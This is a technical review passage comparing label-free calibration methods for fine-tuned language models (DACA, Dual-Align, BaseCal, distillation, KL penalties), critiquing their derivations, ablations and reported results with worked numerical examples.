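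Chen and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. In both versions of Llama-3.1-8B, largely the same heads retrieved the answer, and the ten strongest had almost equal average effects, 0.118 and 0.117. The ten strongest heads that carried the user's suggestion had an average effect of 0.051 in the pre-trained model and 0.116 in the fine-tuned one. Fine-tuning barely changed how the model retrieved answers but more than doubled the strength of an existing bias. A reference model with a weaker form of this bias will give sycophantic answers somewhat too much probability.

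These results are consistent with confidence drift but don't measure it. Chen and colleagues express each head's effect as a share of the total change in the logits. If fine-tuning multiplied all the logits by the same factor above 1, confidence would rise without changing the answer, but the factor would cancel out when the shares were calculated.

Du and colleagues looked for the source of the extra confidence in entropy neurons, which scale the logits up or down without changing their order, much as a temperature does. They found that the pre-trained and fine-tuned models had largely the same entropy neurons with very similar weights, and concluded that these neurons cannot explain the difference in confidence. But they compared only the neurons' weights, not how strongly the neurons respond to a given question, so fine-tuning could still raise confidence by changing the neurons' inputs.

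## Aligning the layers as well as the output

Luo and colleagues designed Dual-Align to correct both confidence drift and process drift. It matches the two models' output distributions and their inferential stability entropy (ISE), a number computed from the layers after the peak divergence layer. On MMLU, Dual-Align reduced the ECE of Llama-3.1-8B to 2.9 points, compared with 7.8 for DACA. That is a large improvement, but Luo and colleagues' explanation for it has several problems.

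### The procedure

For each layer l from the peak divergence layer l* to the last layer, let vₗ be the logit that the logit lens gives for the model's answer. A softmax across the layers, instead of across the options, turns these logits into shares:

sₗ = exp(vₗ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

ISE is the entropy of the shares:

ISE = −Σₗ sₗ log sₗ

It is close to zero when one layer holds nearly the whole share, and it reaches its maximum, log n, when n layers have equal shares. Dual-Align uses it as follows:

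1. Run both models on the same unlabelled questions and store the options' logits at every layer.
2. On each question, find the peak divergence layer and record w, the rise in Jensen–Shannon divergence at that layer. With logarithms to base 2, w is at most 1.
3. Compute the reference's ISE from that layer onwards.
4. Compute the fine-tuned model's ISE in the same way, but with its logits divided by τ. Call it ISE(τ).
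5. Find the τ that minimises the average over all questions of (1 − w) · KL(p ‖ softmax(z / τ)) + w · (ISE(τ) − ISE of the reference)².
6. Divide the fine-tuned model's final logits by this τ on every future question.

The squared difference in step 5 is the process loss. Despite this name and the term "process alignment", the method doesn't change how the fine-tuned model reaches its answers. It leaves the weights and hidden states as they were and fits only one temperature, which is applied at the output. Dual-Align therefore has the same limits in use as DACA. In the earlier examples, it would give the same confidence to the right answer about India and the wrong one about hydrogen.

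Fitting the temperature is more demanding than with DACA because it requires the hidden states of both models at every layer. Using the fitted temperature takes no more compute than with DACA.

### What ISE measures

Three layers are enough to show how the formula behaves:

| Logits of the chosen answer | Shares of the three layers | ISE |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 12 | 9%, 24%, 67% | 0.83 |
| 12, 12, 12 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.10 |
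| 10, 10, 20 | almost 0%, almost 0%, almost 100% | 0.001 |

By Luo and colleagues' formula, ISE is highest when the logits are uniform across layers, and low when the logit at one layer is far above the others. If the logit grows towards the output, that layer is the last one, so a low ISE would indicate a steep late rise. Luo and colleagues instead interpret a low ISE as a sign that the model commits to an answer early and then holds it with rigid, uniform confidence.

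ISE also leaves out the other options, although confidence depends on how far the chosen option's logit exceeds theirs. Suppose the chosen option's logits are 10, 10 and 20, as in the last row. If the other three options each have logits of 6, 6 and 16, the model's confidence is 94.8% at all three layers. If they each have logits of 10, 10 and 16, its confidence is 25% at the first two layers and 94.8% at the last. The ISE is 0.001 in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the model was already confident before the last layer.

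The formula given by Luo and colleagues omits the rescaling step. If their code does too, the omission could matter more for ISE than for the divergences. Hidden states tend to grow in length from layer to layer, and without normalisation the logits can grow with them. ISE would then be low for a reason unrelated to the model's certainty. Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025), in *Calibration Across Layers*, normalise the hidden state before they compute each layer's logits.

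Luo and colleagues support their interpretation with a plot of confidence against ISE for Qwen2.5-14B on MMLU. In the pre-trained model, ISE has a roughly bell-shaped distribution and confidence varies little with ISE. In the fine-tuned model, many answers have confidence near 100% and ISE near zero. They take this as evidence that the fine-tuned model's decisions have become too rigid, but a simpler explanation is possible.

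### Does the loss match the scale of the logits?

If fine-tuning multiplied all of a model's logits by the same factor above 1, its confidence would rise, and its ISE would fall because the differences between layers would grow too. The process loss could then work by finding that factor, which would explain how the loss can help on questions where the models disagree. This is a conjecture that Luo and colleagues neither propose nor test.

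In the earlier disagreement question, the fine-tuned model's logits are (4, 0, 0, 0) and the reference gives B 70% and the other options 10% each, so matching the outputs sends the temperature to infinity. Suppose that over the last three layers the fine-tuned model's logit for A rises through 0, 2 and 4, while the reference's logit for B rises through 0, 0.97 and 1.95. The ISE is 0.44 for the fine-tuned model and 0.84 for the reference. Dividing the fine-tuned model's logits by 2.06 makes the two sequences equal, so the process loss is zero at τ = 2.06, where the confidence in A is 70%. This temperature is finite because the loss compares how fast each model's logit for its own answer rises, even if the answers differ.

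This only works if fine-tuning has stretched the logits evenly. If the fine-tuned model's logits were 10, 10 and 20 instead, and the reference's ISE were 0.83, the process loss would be lowest at a temperature of about 6.7. That temperature gives a confidence of 38% for output logits of (4, 0, 0, 0). The result would be the same even if the model's confidence had been 94.8% at every layer.

Two studies suggest that a scale measured in the middle of a network may not suit its output. *Beyond Depth Truncation* (2026) examines recursive language models, which apply the same layers repeatedly, and fits a temperature to predictions taken at different depths. In models trained at a fixed depth, the temperature was between about 1.4 and 1.6 at every reduced depth and dropped to about 1.0 only at full depth. Joshi and colleagues found that Phi-2's accuracy on humanities questions had largely settled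 by layer 26, but its calibration error rose until about layer 28 and fell by layer 31. If fine-tuning changes this late adjustment, the size of the change cannot be measured at earlier layers.

It is also unclear what would stretch the logits, since Du and colleagues could not trace the extra confidence to entropy neurons.

A simple experiment would be to set τ to the typical ratio between the two models' logit spreads at the output and ignore the intermediate layers. If this did as well as Dual-Align, aligning the layers would be unnecessary.

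### How the two losses combine

The weight w is meant to give the process loss more influence where the models diverge sharply. In the earlier six-layer example, the total divergence reached 0.63 but the largest single rise was 0.33, so the output loss would keep 67% of the weight on that question. Yet Luo and colleagues consider matching outputs counterproductive when the models reach different answers by different processes.

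To see the effect on the temperature, take the earlier set of three agreement questions and one disagreement, with the three-layer logits from the stretching example. Let w be 0 on the agreements and 0.33 on the disagreement:

| Method | Fitted temperature | Confidence on every question |
|---|---|---|
| DACA | 2.06 | 70% |
| Dual-Align | 2.71 | 59% |
| Matching outputs on every question | 3.08 | 55% |

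Dual-Align's confidence falls between those of the other two methods, mostly because it reduces the weight of the output loss on the disagreement to 0.67. That change alone gives a confidence of 59.1%, and the process loss, which aligns the layers, raises it only to 59.4%.

In a real model the process loss could count for much more. With 16 layers, ISE can be as high as 2.8, so the squared difference can be several times larger than the KL divergence. The two losses have different units, so the balance between them is partly arbitrary, although Luo and colleagues present it as an advantage that their weights require no extra setting to tune. Computing ISE with base-2 instead of natural logarithms would roughly double the process loss and change the fitted temperature.

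### Results

Luo and colleagues fitted the temperature on 30% of the questions and tested it on the other 70%, averaging over three runs. ECEs are in points, and they give no figures with labels for two of the models:

| Questions | Fine-tuned model | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Labelled temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.1-8B | 10.8 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7 | 10.3 | 9.4 | – |
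| MMLU | Qwen2.5-14B | 16.7 | 5.1 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| MMLU | Qwen2.5-32B | 11.3 | 11.0 | 9.2 | – |
| MMLU | Gemma-3-27B | 23.8 | 16.8 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| MedMCQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 16.9 | 5.1 | 4.7 | 1.6 |
| MedMCQA | Qwen2.5-14B | 26.9 | 4.9 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| MedMCQA | Gemma-3-27B | 37.1 | 26.9 | 12.9 | 6.9 |

Dual-Align had a lower ECE than DACA in all eight comparisons. For Qwen2.5-14B on both tasks and Gemma on MMLU, the difference between its ECE and that of temperature scaling with labels was within the noise. The paper claims a reduction of more than 30% compared with strong baselines, but only four of the eight comparisons with DACA show one that large. For Llama, ECE was 63% lower than with DACA on MMLU but only 9% lower on MedMCQA, where temperature scaling with labels would have reduced it by about three more points.

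The uncorrected ECE for Qwen2.5-14B is 16.7 in the paper's main results but 23.8 in its comparison of model sizes. The 23.8 is probably a copying error, since both it and its standard deviation match Gemma's to three decimal places.

Llama's large gain on MMLU depends partly on the prompt. Luo and colleagues tried four wordings of the instruction, and the one they used for the main results happens to be the one on which DACA did worst:

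| Wording | Uncorrected | DACA | Dual-Align | Labelled temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (main results) | 10.8 | 7.8 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| B | 13.3 | 5.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| C | 10.2 | 6.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |
| D | 11.9 | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.9 |

Dual-Align clearly improves on DACA with every wording, by 4.9 points with wording A and by 2.6 to 4.1 points with the others.

The gains for Gemma should be read with more caution. In *SupportCal*, DACA brought Gemma-3-27B down to 3.9 points on MedMCQA, compared with 26.9 here. That is also lower than the 6.9 that Luo and colleagues obtained with labels. The two papers probably obtained the model's probabilities in different ways, perhaps with different prompts. Dual-Align's 14-point advantage may therefore come from a set-up in which DACA works unusually badly. *SupportCal* did not test Dual-Align.

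Luo and colleagues also tested a baseline called internal consistency, which measures confidence as the share of layers whose top answer matches the final answer. Its ECE on MMLU was 11.7 for Llama, 32.9 for Qwen2.5-14B and 36.7 for Gemma, worse than no correction for all three models. Agreement between layers is therefore not a usable confidence measure by itself, at least when the models answer without reasoning first.

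The paper's bar charts show Dual-Align outperforming DACA on TruthfulQA, with P(True) as the confidence measure, and on versions of Qwen2.5-7B trained with PPO, DPO and GRPO.

### What the ablations show

To find out which parts of the method matter, Luo and colleagues removed or replaced them one at a time, using Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU:

| What the fit uses | ECE (points, ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
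| No correction | 10.8 ± 0.3 |
| Output loss on every question | 10.3 ± 0.9 |
| Output loss on agreements only (DACA) | 7.8 ± 0.6 |
| Process loss on every question | 6.1 ± 2.0 |
| Output loss on agreements, process loss on disagreements | 5.5 ± 0.9 |
| Both losses, weighted by w (Dual-Align) | 2.9 ± 0.3 |
| Right answers (labelled temperature scaling) | 1.5 ± 0.5 |

Using the output loss on every question is the naive confidence alignment for which Luo and colleagues gave no ECE in their paper on DACA. Here it barely improved on no correction, but it probably turned an over-confident model into an under-confident one. DACA's temperature should be lower than the one from matching on every question, which makes the model more confident. If the model had still been over-confident after matching on every question, DACA would have left it even more over-confident, with an ECE above 10.3 instead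 of 7.8.

The best evidence for the process loss comes from comparing DACA with the version that adds this loss on the disagreements. ECE fell from 7.8 to 5.5 points, and the output loss was the same in both fits. The size of this reduction is uncertain because there were only three runs, with standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.9.

The further drop to 2.9 could come from the process loss or from a change to the output loss. Dual-Align also puts the disagreements back into the output loss at reduced weight, and *SupportCal* found that partial weight on disagreements lowers ECE without any information from the layers. Separating the two causes would require a fit that multiplies the output loss by 1 − w and leaves out the process loss, but this ablation is missing.

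Another ablation replaced the peak divergence layer with a fixed starting layer:

| First layer included in ISE | ECE (points) |
|---|---|
| One quarter of the way through | 4.7 |
| Halfway through | 4.9 |
| Three quarters of the way through | 2.8 |
| Peak divergence layer, in this comparison | 2.4 |
| Peak divergence layer, in the main results | 2.9 |

Luo and colleagues report two ECEs for the full method, 2.4 and a main result of 2.9, although the model, the questions and every baseline result are the same. They conclude from the 2.4 that choosing the layer separately for each question is critical. But always starting three quarters of the way through the layers gives 2.8, and the difference between 2.4 and 2.8 is smaller than the standard deviations of 0.6 and 0.5. With the main result of 2.9, choosing the layer for each question has no benefit over that fixed start. All the fixed layers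 beat DACA, so the method does not seem to depend on finding the point where the models diverge.

### The theorem

Luo and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why matching ISE should improve calibration. It concerns the margin by which the fine-tuned model's answer c beats the other options:

Δ = z_c − log Σ_{i≠c} exp(zᵢ)

Without correction (τ = 1), the model's confidence is exactly σ(Δ), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)). At other temperatures, σ(Δ/τ) only approximates the confidence, and it is too high when τ is above 1. For logits of (4, 0, 0, 0) and τ = 2.06, the approximation gives 80%, while the true value is 70%.

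Let E(τ) be the average squared difference between this approximate confidence and the probability that the answer is right. The theorem states that

E(τ) ≤ average of a · (ISE(τ) − ISE of the reference)² + C

where a varies between questions and C does not depend on τ. A lower process loss would then mean a lower limit on the calibration error.

The first assumption is that the probability of being right equals σ(Δ/κ), where κ is positive and can differ between questions. Dividing by a positive number never changes the sign of Δ, so any answer held with more than 50% confidence must be more likely right than wrong. The assumption therefore allows a model to be 95% confident and right 55% of the time, but it rules out the hydrogen example, in which the model is 94.8% confident and right 10% of the time.

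Under this assumption, confidence and accuracy would be on the same side of 50% in every bin, so ECE would also have to stay below 50 points. *SupportCal* reports an ECE of 50.4 for the uncorrected Gemma-3-4B on MedMCQA. Sampling error could explain the excess over 50, but even an ECE close to 50 would require the model to be certain of nearly every answer and right only about half the time.

The proof first shows that E(τ) is small when 1/τ is close to 1/κ. It then assumes that ISE changes by at least λ for each unit of change in 1/τ, which allows it to replace the gap between temperatures with a gap between ISE values. In the last step, it inserts the reference's ISE between two values for the fine-tuned model, using the inequality

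(x − y)² ≤ (x − r)² + (r − y)²

This is false in general. With x = 2, r = 1 and y = 0, the left side is 4 and the right side is 2. The right side needs a factor of 2, which appears in a bracketed remark in the proof but not in the theorem. Doubling both terms of the bound fixes the error.

A more serious problem is that r could be any number. The proof never uses Luo and colleagues' assumption that κ depends on the reference's ISE. It would work just as well with an untrained network's ISE, because C absorbs the mismatch. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer the reference's ISE as a target unless C is small, and checking that requires labels.

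C may well be large. The proof sets a = Δ²/(16λ²), so a grows quickly when ISE barely responds to temperature, as happens when ISE is near zero. For example, with output logits of (4, 0, 0, 0), layer logits of 10, 10 and 20, κ = 2 and temperatures of 1 or more, λ is about 0.16 and a is about 21. If the reference's ISE missed the ideal value by only 0.2, such a question would add 21 × 0.2² = 0.84 to the average that makes up C. But the squared error can't exceed 0.25 under the first assumption, so a bound of 0.84 doesn't help identify the best temperature. In the plot for the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, many answers have an ISE close to zero, where the bound is weakest.

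## Asking the reference to judge the fine-tuned model's answer

DACA, SupportCal and Dual-Align all end with a single temperature, which cannot lower the confidence of one answer without lowering the rest. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses no temperature. The fine-tuned model writes each answer, and the probability that the reference model assigns to that answer becomes its confidence. Questions on which the two models disagree need no filter or weight, because the confidence always refers to the answer that the user sees. The method also works on free text, for which DACA has to add a true-or-false question.

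Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023), in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, had already paired GPT-4's answers with Llama 2's confidence, because GPT-4's probabilities were not available at the time. This separated right answers from wrong ones better than asking GPT-4 how sure it was. Their explanation is that questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. But they used Llama 2's confidence in its own answer, not in GPT-4's. If GPT-4 chose B and Llama 2 gave C a probability of 80%, they used 80% as the confidence in B. BaseCal would use Llama 2's probability for B, which is at most 20%.

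Another reason not to let the fine-tuned model judge itself is that it may favor its own answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* describes a test in which six fine-tuned models rated whether a given answer to an MMLU question was true. On average, they gave "true" 15.8 points more probability when the answer appeared as their own than when it appeared as the user's. Presenting it as the user's cut ECE by 9.8 points and needs no second model. The pre-trained versions were still better calibrated, with an average ECE of 9.6 points compared with 28.8 for the fine-tuned models in chat format.

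### Re-evaluation

Let x be the question and y₁ to y_T the tokens of the fine-tuned model's answer. The first version of BaseCal, re-evaluation, computes

c = (1/T) Σₜ P_ref(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The reference takes the question and the finished answer as input and computes the probability of each answer token given the text before it. These probabilities are then averaged. This requires no training or matching, but in use, every answer needs a full pass through the reference, and both models have to stay in memory. The pass is much faster than generating an answer, because the reference can process all the tokens at once.

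On a multiple-choice question the answer is one letter, so c is the reference's probability for that letter. In the earlier examples, re-evaluation gives 70% for Canberra and 10% each for India and hydrogen. This corrects the confidence in the sycophantic answer about hydrogen, but the confidence in the answer about India is badly wrong.

### Projection

The second version avoids running the reference in use. It relies on the two models' final hidden states and has four steps:

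1. Let the fine-tuned model answer up to 10,000 unlabelled questions.
2. Run both models on these questions and answers, and store the final hidden state from which each model predicts each answer token.
3. Train a linear map, Wh + b, that turns the fine-tuned model's state h into the reference's state at the same position. The loss is the squared distance between the two, and both models stay frozen.
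4. For each new answer, apply the map to the fine-tuned model's states, pass the results through the reference's output layer (its unembedding matrix and a softmax), and average the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

The method therefore matches hidden states on both agreement and disagreement questions. The answers do not change, because the mapped states are used only to compute confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, the map has about 17 million parameters and the output layer about 525 million, so the extra computation is roughly 7% of a full pass through the reference. The method needs the reference's weights, so the reference cannot be a model available only through a company's interface.

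### Results

Tan and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo2-7B on MMLU and four sets of factual questions with free-form answers. The prompts contained five worked examples and asked for brief answers. Another language model graded the free-form answers, and its verdict differed from a human's on 1 of 100. The table gives ECE in points, averaged over the three models:

| Questions | Uncorrected | Confidence stated in words | Projection | Re-evaluation | Labelled temperature scaling |
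|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 24.2 | 22.4 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Natural Questions | 48.3 | 31.5 | 28.6 | 26.4 | 8.4 |
| WebQuestions | 39.9 | 33.6 | 19.5 | 18.1 | 7.8 |
| SQuAD | 52.4 | 37.9 | 32.0 | 27.7 | 8.2 |
| MMLU | 20.4 | 18.4 | 5.8 | 4.1 | 14.3 |
| Average | 37.0 | 28.7 | 18.6 | 16.4 | 8.7 |

The headline 42.9% reduction in ECE, from 28.7 to 16.4, compares re-evaluation with confidence stated in words, which was the best on average of the label-free baselines that run on all five sets. The other such baselines were the fine-tuned model's own token probabilities, P(True), and semantic entropy, which samples ten answers and measures how much their meanings vary. Projection reduced ECE by 35.3%.

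DACA is a stronger competitor, though Tan and colleagues could run it only on MMLU. Its average ECE was 5.8 points, the same as projection's. Re-evaluation had a lower ECE than DACA for all three models, but the difference for Llama was small (3.8 against 4.7). Llama's Brier score improved more clearly, from 0.180 with DACA to 0.147 with re-evaluation. This suggests that re-evaluation is better at separating right answers from wrong ones, and adjusting a temperature can hardly improve that separation.

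Labelled temperature scaling probably did poorly on MMLU because of its training data. Tan and colleagues fitted the temperature on nearly 100,000 questions, several times as many as MMLU contains, so most of them must come from other tests. On the free-form sets, the labelled temperature was better on average, and by a wide margin on three of the four.

They also show that projection gives higher accuracy among the TriviaQA answers above any confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.95. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because any method that lowers confidence leaves fewer answers above a fixed threshold, and those are usually the ones more likely to be correct. A fair comparison would accept the same number of answers under each method.

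### Variations on the projection

Both methods had lower calibration error with larger models. On TriviaQA, projection's ECE fell from 13.9 points with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to 5.0 with the 72-billion-parameter version, and re-evaluation's fell from 11.2 to 4.4. Projection also worked after each stage of Olmo2's fine-tuning, with ECEs of 5.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 2.7 after DPO and 3.1 after reinforcement learning.

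A map trained on one set of free-form questions worked about as well on the others, but when a labelled temperature was applied to a new set, ECE worsened by 8.9 points on average for Llama. The labelled temperature depends on the model's accuracy on the questions used to fit it. The map is trained without accuracy information, so it can't overfit to that accuracy.

Replacing the linear map with a three-layer network lowered average ECE only from 13.8 to 12.3, and the effect was inconsistent. On TriviaQA, it improved Qwen's ECE from 13.9 to 5.0 but worsened Llama's from 3.9 to 15.3.

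Changing the loss could harm calibration more. When Tan and colleagues trained the map to match only the direction of the reference's hidden states, Llama's ECE on TriviaQA rose to 61.3 points, with a Brier score of 0.606. The two values are nearly equal, as they would be if confidence were close to zero on every answer, because both would then be close to the accuracy. This probably happened because the length of a hidden state affects how far apart the logits are, and this loss does not constrain length.

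By the same reasoning, this failed map's ECE of 24.8 on Natural Questions implies that Llama answered only about a quarter of those questions correctly. Re-evaluation's ECE was 24.6, almost the same as giving every answer a confidence of zero, although its Brier score was somewhat better. The remaining error must be mostly over-confidence, because Llama's accuracy fell from about 61% on TriviaQA to 25% on Natural Questions, while the reference model's confidence in Llama's answers fell only from roughly 60% to 50%.

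### What an average over tokens measures

Averaging over tokens could explain why confidence fell so little. Suppose the question is who painted *The Night Watch*, and the answer, "Rembrandt van Rijn", takes four tokens. The reference gives 30% to the first token, which identifies the painter, and 99% to each of the other three, which complete a familiar name. The probability of the whole answer is the product, 29%, but the average is 82%. So a reference whose probabilities are perfectly calibrated can still yield an over-confident score. *Language Model Cascades* (2024) describes the same problem with both sums and averages, in which many predictable words can obscure one uncertain name.

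Wording matters too. Suppose the reference gives Canberra 70% and Sydney 20% as the capital of Australia, whether the city stands alone or ends the sentence "The capital of Australia is …". After five brief examples, a full sentence is unexpected, so "The" gets only 5%. The next four words get 90%, 99%, 99% and 97%. Counting each word as one token, the borrowed confidences are:

| Wording | Canberra | Sydney |
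|---|---|---|
| City alone | 70% | 20% |
| Full sentence | 77% | 68% |

The sentence adds no evidence for either city, yet confidence in the wrong answer more than triples. The gap in confidence between the right and wrong answers shrinks from 50 points to 8 because the city is now only one of six tokens.

A conversational opening such as "Great question!" would lower the measured confidence of a confident answer, since a pre-trained model gives such phrases little probability. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) found that pre-trained and fine-tuned models differ mainly on words of this sort, including transitions and safety disclaimers. Re-evaluation therefore partly measures how much a reply sounds like an assistant. Reinforcement learning on reasoning may be different. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), it changed few tokens, mostly words used in calculation, such as "count" and "sum".

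Dividing by the number of tokens does not remove the influence of length either. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (2025) cites evidence that length-normalised scores still match answer quality poorly. Grading can hide the problem, because some automatic measures of correctness also depend on length. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) found that length alone looked like a competitive confidence score under measures based on word overlap, but ranked last when a language model did the grading. Tan and colleagues' choice of grader therefore makes this artefact less likely. They did not test long answers, which they list as a limitation.

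One way around the problem is to compare meanings instead of tokens. Nakkiran and colleagues counted how often sampled replies agreed, treating "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" as the same answer. They found that pre-trained models were well calibrated whether they replied in a word or a sentence. One could set the confidence in a fine-tuned model's answer to the share of the reference's replies that mean the same thing. Wording would then matter little, but the reference would have to write dozens of replies to every question.

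### When the reference lacks the knowledge

Suppose a fine-tuned model was trained on news from 2025, while its reference was trained on nothing later than 2023. When asked who became pope in May 2025, the fine-tuned model correctly answers "Leo", and it is right on 90% of such questions. The reference can only guess at a papal name and gives "Leo" a probability of 3%. Re-evaluation reports that 3% as the confidence in the answer, so a system that accepts answers above 60% would reject a correct one.

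If the model writes "Leo XIV" instead, the confidence rises to 49%. The reference's training data covers Leo XIII, so the reference gives "XIV" 95% after "Leo", and averaging that with the 3% for "Leo" gives 49%. The higher confidence isn't better evidence that the answer is correct. If the reference also gave "Pius" 3%, the wrong answer "Pius XIII" would get 49% too, because the last Pius was Pius XII and "XIII" would be just as predictable after "Pius".

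What the fine-tuned model has newly learned can also make re-evaluation's confidence too low across a whole set of questions. In the earlier invented case where the fine-tuned model was right on 70% of the questions, re-evaluation would give its answers an average confidence of 54%, no better than fitting one temperature on every question. DACA's 65% is closer to the actual 70%. So having the reference judge the fine-tuned model's answer is not enough if the fine-tuned model has better evidence for that answer. But re-evaluation had a lower ECE than DACA on MMLU, so the three models tested there had probably learned little that their references did not know.

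Projection might handle new knowledge differently. The map is trained to reproduce the reference's hidden state, so a perfect map would erase whatever fine-tuning had added. A linear map trained mostly on familiar questions may keep some of it, and "Leo" would then get more than 3%. Such a map would also keep some learned biases, such as the one behind the hydrogen answer. Tan and colleagues did not test either case.

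### Answers that follow a chain of reasoning

Tan and colleagues leave complex reasoning to future work. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026) tests re-evaluation on five Qwen3 models that reason before they answer. The matching pre-trained models scored each final answer twice, once without the reasoning and once with it. The paper reports calibration error as the root mean square of the gaps, so its figures are not directly comparable with the ECEs above. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance.

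| Questions | Error, answer only | Error, with reasoning | AUROC, answer only | AUROC, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| PolyMath (maths in eight languages) | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.35 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| TriviaQA | 0.48 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| WebQuestions | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.43 |

The models answered 91% of the GSM8K questions correctly, so an error of 0.81 can only come from severe under-confidence. As in the earlier 17 × 24 example, the reference has to recognise the result without doing the calculation. Zollo and colleagues attribute the failure to a shift in the kind of text the reference has to score.

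The prompt's format probably contributed too. Trivia needs no calculation, yet the AUROC on TriviaQA was also at chance. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning and contained no worked examples, so an immediate answer was an unlikely continuation whether or not it was right. Tan and colleagues' five brief examples avoid this problem, which may be why their results on TriviaQA are much better.

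Including the reasoning lowers the error but leaves the answer with little effect on the average token probability. If a response has 1,000 tokens and three of them are the answer, changing the probability of those three from 100% to zero lowers the average by only 0.3 percentage points. Scoring only the answer, with the reasoning as context, would not help much either, because the reference, like the reasoning model itself, could repeat the result stated in the reasoning.

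With the reasoning included, the AUROC was below 0.5 on all five sets, so wrong answers tended to get higher confidence than right ones. This may be because failed attempts are longer and repeat themselves, and repeated text is easy to predict. *TokUR* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. On three sets of maths problems, the length of the reasoning was itself a competitive predictor of error, and dividing a response's log-probability by its length made wrong reasoning harder to detect.

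## Training the model's weights to imitate the reference's probabilities

A single temperature changes confidence by the same rule on every question, and BaseCal's trained projection corrects confidence without touching the model that gives the answers. Knowledge distillation changes that model itself. It trains one model, the student, to reproduce the probabilities of another, the teacher. To borrow confidence this way, one would make the fine-tuned model the student and the reference its teacher, and minimise

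L(θ) = (1/N) Σₙ KL(pₙ ‖ qₙ(θ))

where θ stands for all the student's weights and qₙ(θ) is its distribution on question n. This is the objective used earlier to fit one temperature, except that training can now adjust billions of numbers.

The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of option i is qᵢ − pᵢ, where qᵢ is the fine-tuned model's probability for that option and pᵢ is the reference's. On each question, training therefore lowers the logits of options where qᵢ is greater than pᵢ and raises those where it is smaller. Suppose the fine-tuned model's logits are (4, 0, 0, 0) on two questions, and the reference gives the first option 90% on one question and 50% on the other. A single temperature gives that option the same probability on both questions, and the best fit is 70%. Training the weights can produce 90% and 50% if the model's hidden states distinguish the two questions.

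Training can also change the answers. In the earlier example where the reference preferred B with 70%, no temperature could move the fine-tuned model from A to B, but distillation makes it answer B with 70% confidence. In the earlier invented case, the fine-tuned model was right on 70% of the questions and its calibrated reference on 60%. Perfect imitation would reduce the ECE to zero, but accuracy would fall to 60%, and the developers would have spent compute to reproduce the model they started from.

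Where labels exist, developers often add the ordinary loss on correct answers. If imitation has weight λ and the labels have weight 1 − λ, the distribution that minimizes the combined loss is λ times the reference's probabilities plus 1 − λ times the true frequencies. For the question about the most populous country, the reference gives India 10%, but such answers are right 90% of the time. With λ = 0.7, the student would give India 34%, so it would probably go back to answering China.

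Without labels, one could train only on questions where the two models give the same answer, as DACA does when fitting its temperature. Imitating the reference on these questions doesn't require the fine-tuned model to change its answers. But the model uses the same weights for every question, so this training can still change its answers to other questions.

### The KL penalty in preference training

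Preference training and reinforcement learning often include a weak pull of this kind already. Developers subtract from the reward a penalty γ · KL(q ‖ p₀), where p₀ is the model as it stood before that stage and γ sets the strength. If rᵢ is the expected reward for answer i, the best distribution is

qᵢ ∝ p₀ᵢ · exp(rᵢ / γ)

This formula keeps the starting probabilities but multiplies each by a factor that depends on the reward. In the earlier example, the first of two answers was right 60% of the time and the second 40%, and training on reward alone raised the model's confidence in the first to 100%. The table shows what happens with a penalty if the starting model gives the first answer its correct probability of 60%. The last column shows the same for the India question, treated as having two options.

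| Penalty strength γ | Confidence in the answer that is right 60% of the time | Confidence in India (starts at 10%, right 90% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 73% |
| 0.1 | 92% | 99.7% |

A strong penalty keeps the confidence in the first answer almost right but prevents the model from learning most of the new knowledge about India. Weakening the penalty lets the model learn it but makes both answers over-confident. At γ = 0.18, the model would give India the correct 90% but the other answer 82%.

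The direction of the divergence, KL(q ‖ p₀), makes the penalty even weaker, so moving from 60% to complete certainty adds a penalty of only 0.51γ.

The penalty also covers the whole reply, most of which is wording, and p₀ is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, which may itself be over-confident. DPO's loss is derived from the penalised objective above, but DPO still worsened Tülu 3's calibration and raised Zephyr's confidence, so the penalty did not prevent over-confidence in either model. It is unclear how much the penalty limited over-confidence, because comparing a model before and after one training run doesn't vary γ.

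### A student copies its teacher's errors

Imitation works well if the teacher is calibrated and the student learns from its full distribution. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) pre-trained language models on the next-token probabilities of other pre-trained models. The teachers had ECEs of only 0.4 to 0.6 points on next-token prediction, and a student with 198 million parameters was also well calibrated. The same student became over-confident when trained only on each teacher's most probable token. With more training text, calibration worsened for this over-confident student but improved for the one trained on the full distribution.

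A student can be calibrated without matching its teacher exactly, but its training targets must be right on average. A small student can't distinguish all the contexts that its teacher can. Suppose two equally common contexts look the same to the student, and a calibrated teacher gives the same next token a probability of 90% in one and 50% in the other. The student's loss is lowest when it gives the token 70% in both, which matches how often the token follows across the two contexts. If the training data contain only the teacher's top choice, and that is this token in both contexts, the student learns to give it 100%.

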